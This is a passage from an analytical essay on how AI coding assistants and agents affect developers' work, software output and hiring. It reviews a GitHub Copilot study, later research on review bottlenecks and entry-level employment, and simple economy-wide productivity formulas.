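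Coding agents, which carry out whole programming tasks, differ even more from the Copilot that Hoffmann studied. Awan (2026) examined 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after they began working with agents. Their coding effort stayed about the same, but they tested their code somewhat more and their descriptions of proposed changes became 77% longer. Awan therefore didn't find the shift towards coding that Hoffmann found, although the two studies measured effort differently.

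Awan found that reviews became faster, less detailed and more lenient after agents arrived, but that the same changes occurred among 228 developers in repositories with no agent activity. Awan concluded that the changes came from wider trends in software development. In a simple before-and-after comparison, they would have looked like an effect of the agents. Hoffmann's comparison across the cut-off also protects against trends that affect everyone. But if AI was changing reviewing everywhere, including in projects that didn't use it directly, the comparison group in either study would hide that effect.

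### How other researchers cite the study

Researchers who cite the Copilot study usually report the direction of its result correctly but often leave out its limits. *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review written partly at the International Labour Organization, describes the result twice in one list of findings. One entry says that open-source developers now focus more on coding and less on management, and adds that traditional companies often change little. The next doesn't mention open source and says that AI adoption in software development moves "time" from project management to technical work, although Hoffmann's study counted actions, not time.

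Other authors misdescribe the study's setting, method or subject. Song and colleagues list it among research on "organizational settings" and contrast it with their own work on volunteers, although both use open-source projects on GitHub. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) attributes the result to a "staggered rollout" of Copilot, but Hoffmann's study relied on an eligibility cut-off. It was the customer-support study that used a staggered rollout. Yeverechyahu and colleagues group Hoffmann's study with work on "aggregate productivity metrics", although its main subject was how developers divide their activity.

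Cui and colleagues are more careful about the strength of the evidence. They call the study observational and list the lack of random assignment as a drawback of such work. That is fair, although a cut-off that developers can't manipulate gives better evidence than simply comparing users with non-users. The authors don't mention in any of these passages how few of the developers used Copilot.

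## What does the study imply for forecasts of AI's effect on jobs?

On its own, the Copilot study implies little about jobs. To forecast AI's effect on employment, an economist has to estimate which tasks AI changes, whether output then rises, and whether employers respond by hiring more or fewer people. Hoffmann and colleagues studied only the first of these. They had data on what maintainers did on GitHub, but not on whether they had jobs, what they earned or who managed them.

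Newer studies suggest that much of the extra code doesn't lead to more finished software, and that companies using Copilot may hire fewer junior programmers.

Faster work can raise or lower employment. In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026) of the Federal Reserve explain that the result depends on how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper. Companies need more programmers if demand grows faster than each programmer's output, and fewer if it grows more slowly. Crane and Soto expect a rise in employment to be more likely in the long run, because businesses need time to develop new products.

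In US survey data, employment in coding jobs kept growing after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than before. Weak growth in the industries that employ coders did not account for the slowdown, though the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused it. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues found that demand fell for the occupations whose tasks AI can most easily help with or do, but AI also made firms more productive, and they hired more people overall.

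### The $468 million estimate

Hoffmann and colleagues come closest to an economic forecast when they put a value on developers trying new programming languages. They took the median salary for each language from a 2023 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Median salaries were 1.4% higher for the languages that eligible developers worked with, or $1,683 a year on a baseline of $119,371. They then subtracted Copilot's $120 price and multiplied by 300,000 eligible maintainers to get $468 million a year.

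This doesn't mean that anyone's pay rose. A developer who contributes to a project in a new language may not know it well enough to get a job using it, and many already have jobs that pay the same whatever they do on GitHub. Salaries also differ between languages partly because different people use them. A language favoured by experienced engineers at banks will have a high median salary, but trying it doesn't give a beginner their experience or jobs.

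The calculation also has the same take-up problem as the main results. The $1,683 is an average over everyone with free access, but only 6.1% of them became users because of it. If those extra users accounted for the whole gain, they would have moved to languages paying an average of about $27,600 a year more, or 23% of the baseline salary. The calculation then applies an estimate from developers near the eligibility cut-off to all 300,000 maintainers, including those on far more popular projects.

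The authors call the figure "back-of-the-envelope" and acknowledge that it ignores general equilibrium effects, such as wages for a programming language falling once many more people know it. They still think it is much too low, because it leaves out Copilot's effect on productivity and any benefit unrelated to new languages. It could well be too low as an estimate of Copilot's total value, but those omissions don't make it a better estimate of pay.

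### More code, but not as much more software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of AI tools. These were autocomplete (like the Copilot Hoffmann studied), interactive agents that edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents that complete an assigned task alone. They measured coding activity by commits, or saved sets of changes. Commits rose by about 40% with autocomplete, 140% once developers also used interactive agents, and 180% with autonomous agents as well. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that other people can use.

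The table shows what each type of tool added, 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted it.

| Measure | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work that finished software still needs, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They model production as a series of stages, each combining the output of the stage before with new effort. If the earlier stage produces *A* times as much and effort at the next stage stays the same, output there grows by a factor of

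*[θA<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − θ)]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ*

Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when the stage before it produces 1% more, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the earlier stage's output and effort at the later one. The researchers estimate σ at 0.25, so extra code is a poor replacement for missing review. If θ were 0.5, a figure invented for illustration, doubling the code without adding review effort would raise the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

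Hoffmann and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that coding and project management are substitutes, with an elasticity above 1. Both findings can be right, because Hoffmann's elasticity describes how developers choose between activities, while Demirer's describes what finished software requires. A developer may replace reviewing with coding, but somebody still has to review the code. If developers cut back on that work, as those in Hoffmann's study did, output rises less. In the same invented example, doubling the code while reducing effort at the next stage by a tenth would raise output by 10% instead of 21%.

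Developers in Demirer's study chose when to adopt each tool, and people often pick up new tools when they are about to get busy. To gauge the effect of this timing, the researchers looked at developers who adopted Docker, a tool without AI that packages software to run on different computers. Their commits rose by 23% in the long run. Docker may itself make people more productive, but the comparison leaves some doubt about how much of the 36% increase for autocomplete came from Copilot. The much larger increases for interactive agents are harder to explain by timing. Agents tend to write longer code than people do, though, so some of the growth in lines of code may be padding.

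More releases don't guarantee more users, either. Demirer and colleagues examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. In most of them, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers expect better AI to relieve the bottlenecks, which could narrow the gap between code and releases.

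The bottleneck is easier to see inside companies. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared early adopters of AI with later adopters and firms that had not adopted it, using 718 firms that track their engineering teams' work with a service called Jellyfish. After firms adopted coding agents, engineers submitted 23% more pull requests. But reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The number of completed tasks and projects did not rise significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12%.

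Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment. They could rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total staff, but their estimate for engineers is much less precise, so they could rule out only a fall of more than 13.8% for that group.

These results are evidence against the expectation that AI will reduce coordination work in companies. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues included that expectation among their review's main findings, based on evidence from software development. One person can do less reviewing while the organisation needs more of it. However, Chen and Stratton attribute the review bottleneck to agents, and older assistants had smaller effects, increasing commits by 9%.

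Research on those older assistants gives some support to Hoffmann's finding of a shift towards coding. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, classified about 17 million task descriptions from 500 firms. Before AI, 54% of an engineer's tasks were coding tasks that needed little knowledge of the company, the kind AI helps with most. Adopting Copilot or Cursor raised that share by one percentage point. A small change makes sense if managers decide who does what, though Hoffmann measured actions on GitHub rather than assigned tasks. Chen and Stratton concluded that companies were asking for more code, not freeing engineers for higher-level work.

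### Will companies need fewer managers?

To test Hoffmann's prediction of flatter hierarchies, researchers would need to know how many managers companies employ and how many people report to each. Direct evidence on generative AI is scarce. The closest is *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce*, a study of earlier kinds of AI by Babina, Fedyk and colleagues. As firms invested in AI, the share of their staff in junior jobs rose, and the shares in middle management and senior roles fell.

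That matches the prediction, but managers' share of staff can fall even if their number doesn't. If a company with 10 managers among 100 employees hires 25 juniors, managers fall from 10% of staff to 8%. The firms also moved towards more educated workers and specialists in science and technology, so they may have been building new technical teams rather than making the change Hoffmann described.

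Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives, who on balance predicted small job losses from AI in the near term. Executives at larger companies expected deeper cuts in routine clerical jobs, while those at smaller companies expected to add more technical staff. Cutting clerical jobs could leave each manager with fewer people to manage, and would not flatten a hierarchy.

### Will companies hire fewer beginners?

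There is much better evidence on entry-level jobs, which Nagle urged companies to protect. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. The gap had widened since they first reported it in August 2025, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

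A comparison of occupations can't by itself show whether the employers using AI are the ones hiring fewer young people. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, checked this in Denmark by linking surveys of 25,000 workers to official employment records. They also found that early-career employment fell in exposed occupations, but firms that adopted chatbots did not drive the fall, since employment of young people changed no differently at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Chatbot users' earnings and hours did not change on average, and Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects above 2%, even though 85% of users said they used the time they saved for other tasks. So people's tasks can change a good deal without much change in pay or hours.

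The Danish result is a good reason not to attribute the whole US gap to AI, but it doesn't rule AI out as a cause. The Danish records end in December 2024, before coding agents became common and eighteen months before the US data end. Comparing adopters with non-adopters could also miss part of AI's effect. An employer that doesn't yet use AI might stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them, or because it is losing business to rivals that use AI.

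Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, test Copilot's effect on hiring more directly. They studied 5,425 large companies that already paid for GitHub's business service. Each company's contract review date was set before the business version of Copilot launched, and the review gave GitHub a chance to sell it. Companies with earlier reviews therefore tended to adopt Copilot earlier, for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. A review raised adoption by 19.3 percentage points within a year and lowered technical hiring by about 8%.

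From these figures, Raymond and Dillon estimate that Copilot reduced technical hiring by 36%, and hiring of junior software engineers by 45%, at companies that adopted it because of a review. The 95% confidence intervals are very wide, at 3% to 65% and 1% to 85% respectively. Raymond and Dillon detected no change in how many people left or in the number of technical staff. The estimated fall in hiring is compatible with Chen and Stratton's employment result, because lower hiring takes time to reduce a workforce. If companies hired technical staff at the sample's average rate of about 2.5% of headcount a month, a 36% cut lasting a year would reduce technical staff by roughly a tenth, which Chen and Stratton's estimate for engineers doesn't rule out.

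*Firms' GitHub Copilot adoption and labor market outcomes for software engineers* reports the opposite association. Companies that adopted Copilot were about 3–5% more likely to hire software engineers in a given month, mainly because they hired more beginners. But growing companies may be more likely to buy Copilot. Raymond and Dillon found that software teams were already expanding before companies adopted it, and a simple before-and-after comparison in their data also showed a small rise in employment. Their comparison by contract date deals with this problem, so it is more convincing, although the size of the effect it estimates is very uncertain.

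The larger shift towards coding among less experienced maintainers describes how existing contributors divided their activity, so it does not help predict whether employers will hire more or fewer beginners. That decision depends on what a beginner would add, what they would cost and whether a senior engineer with AI could do the same work. AI could help beginners more than anyone else and still lower demand for them if it also lets fewer people write all the code a company wants.

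Raymond and Dillon found that hiring fell for junior software engineers, who mostly code, but not detectably for juniors who run computer systems and infrastructure. This suggests that a tool that draws beginners towards coding might even be risky for them, since it may lead them into work for which companies are hiring less.

### Economy-wide forecasts

Some economists estimate AI's effect on the whole economy with a simple formula:

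*Productivity gain = share of work affected × average cost saving*

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, bases his forecast on the share of tasks AI affects and how much it saves on them. For example, if AI affects a fifth of all work and makes it 25% cheaper, the gain is 5%. *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026) explains that he separates tasks that AI learns easily, because their results can be checked objectively, from tasks that need judgement in context. According to Humlum and Vestergaard, he predicts that AI will raise annual productivity growth by less than 0.07 percentage points over ten years.

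A calculation by the economist Charles Jones allows for much larger gains. If AI fully automates tasks that account for a share *s* of spending, output can grow by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*). If those tasks account for a fifth of spending, the maximum gain is 25%. But Demirer and colleagues show that this formula corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of one half. With their own estimate of 0.25 for software, the maximum gain would be only about 8%.

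Neither calculation predicts employment. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, made such a prediction in 2025, saying that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The Copilot study can't support or refute his forecast.

The study raises a problem for forecasts that assume people keep dividing their work in the same way. In an invented example, a team works 100 hours a week, and each project needs four hours of coding, four of coordination and two of other work, so the team finishes ten projects a week. AI then cuts the coding to three hours per project. The formula gives a saving of 10%, because coding was 40% of the work and now takes 25% less time. The team's gain depends on how it uses the saved time.

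| What happens after AI speeds up coding | Projects finished per week |
|---|---|
| The team divides its time to finish as many projects as possible | 11.1 |
| The team spends all the saved time on more coding | 10 |
| The team also moves four hours from coordination to coding | 9 |
| Each project now needs only three hours of coordination, and the team adjusts | 12.5 |

When the team spends the saved time on coding, it writes enough code for more than 13 projects but can coordinate only ten. If it moves another four hours out of coordination, its output falls below the level before AI. The last row assumes, as Hoffmann's explanation does, that developers solve more problems alone and projects need less coordination. In each of the last three rows, coding would make up a larger share of the team's recorded actions, so a researcher couldn't tell from activity shares like Hoffmann's whether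 output had fallen 10% or risen 25%.

The firms Chen and Stratton studied look most like the second row, with more code, slower reviews and no clear increase in finished work. Even if the team completes 11.1 projects, its employer will need all 100 hours only if customers want 11% more projects. If customers still want ten, 90 hours are enough.
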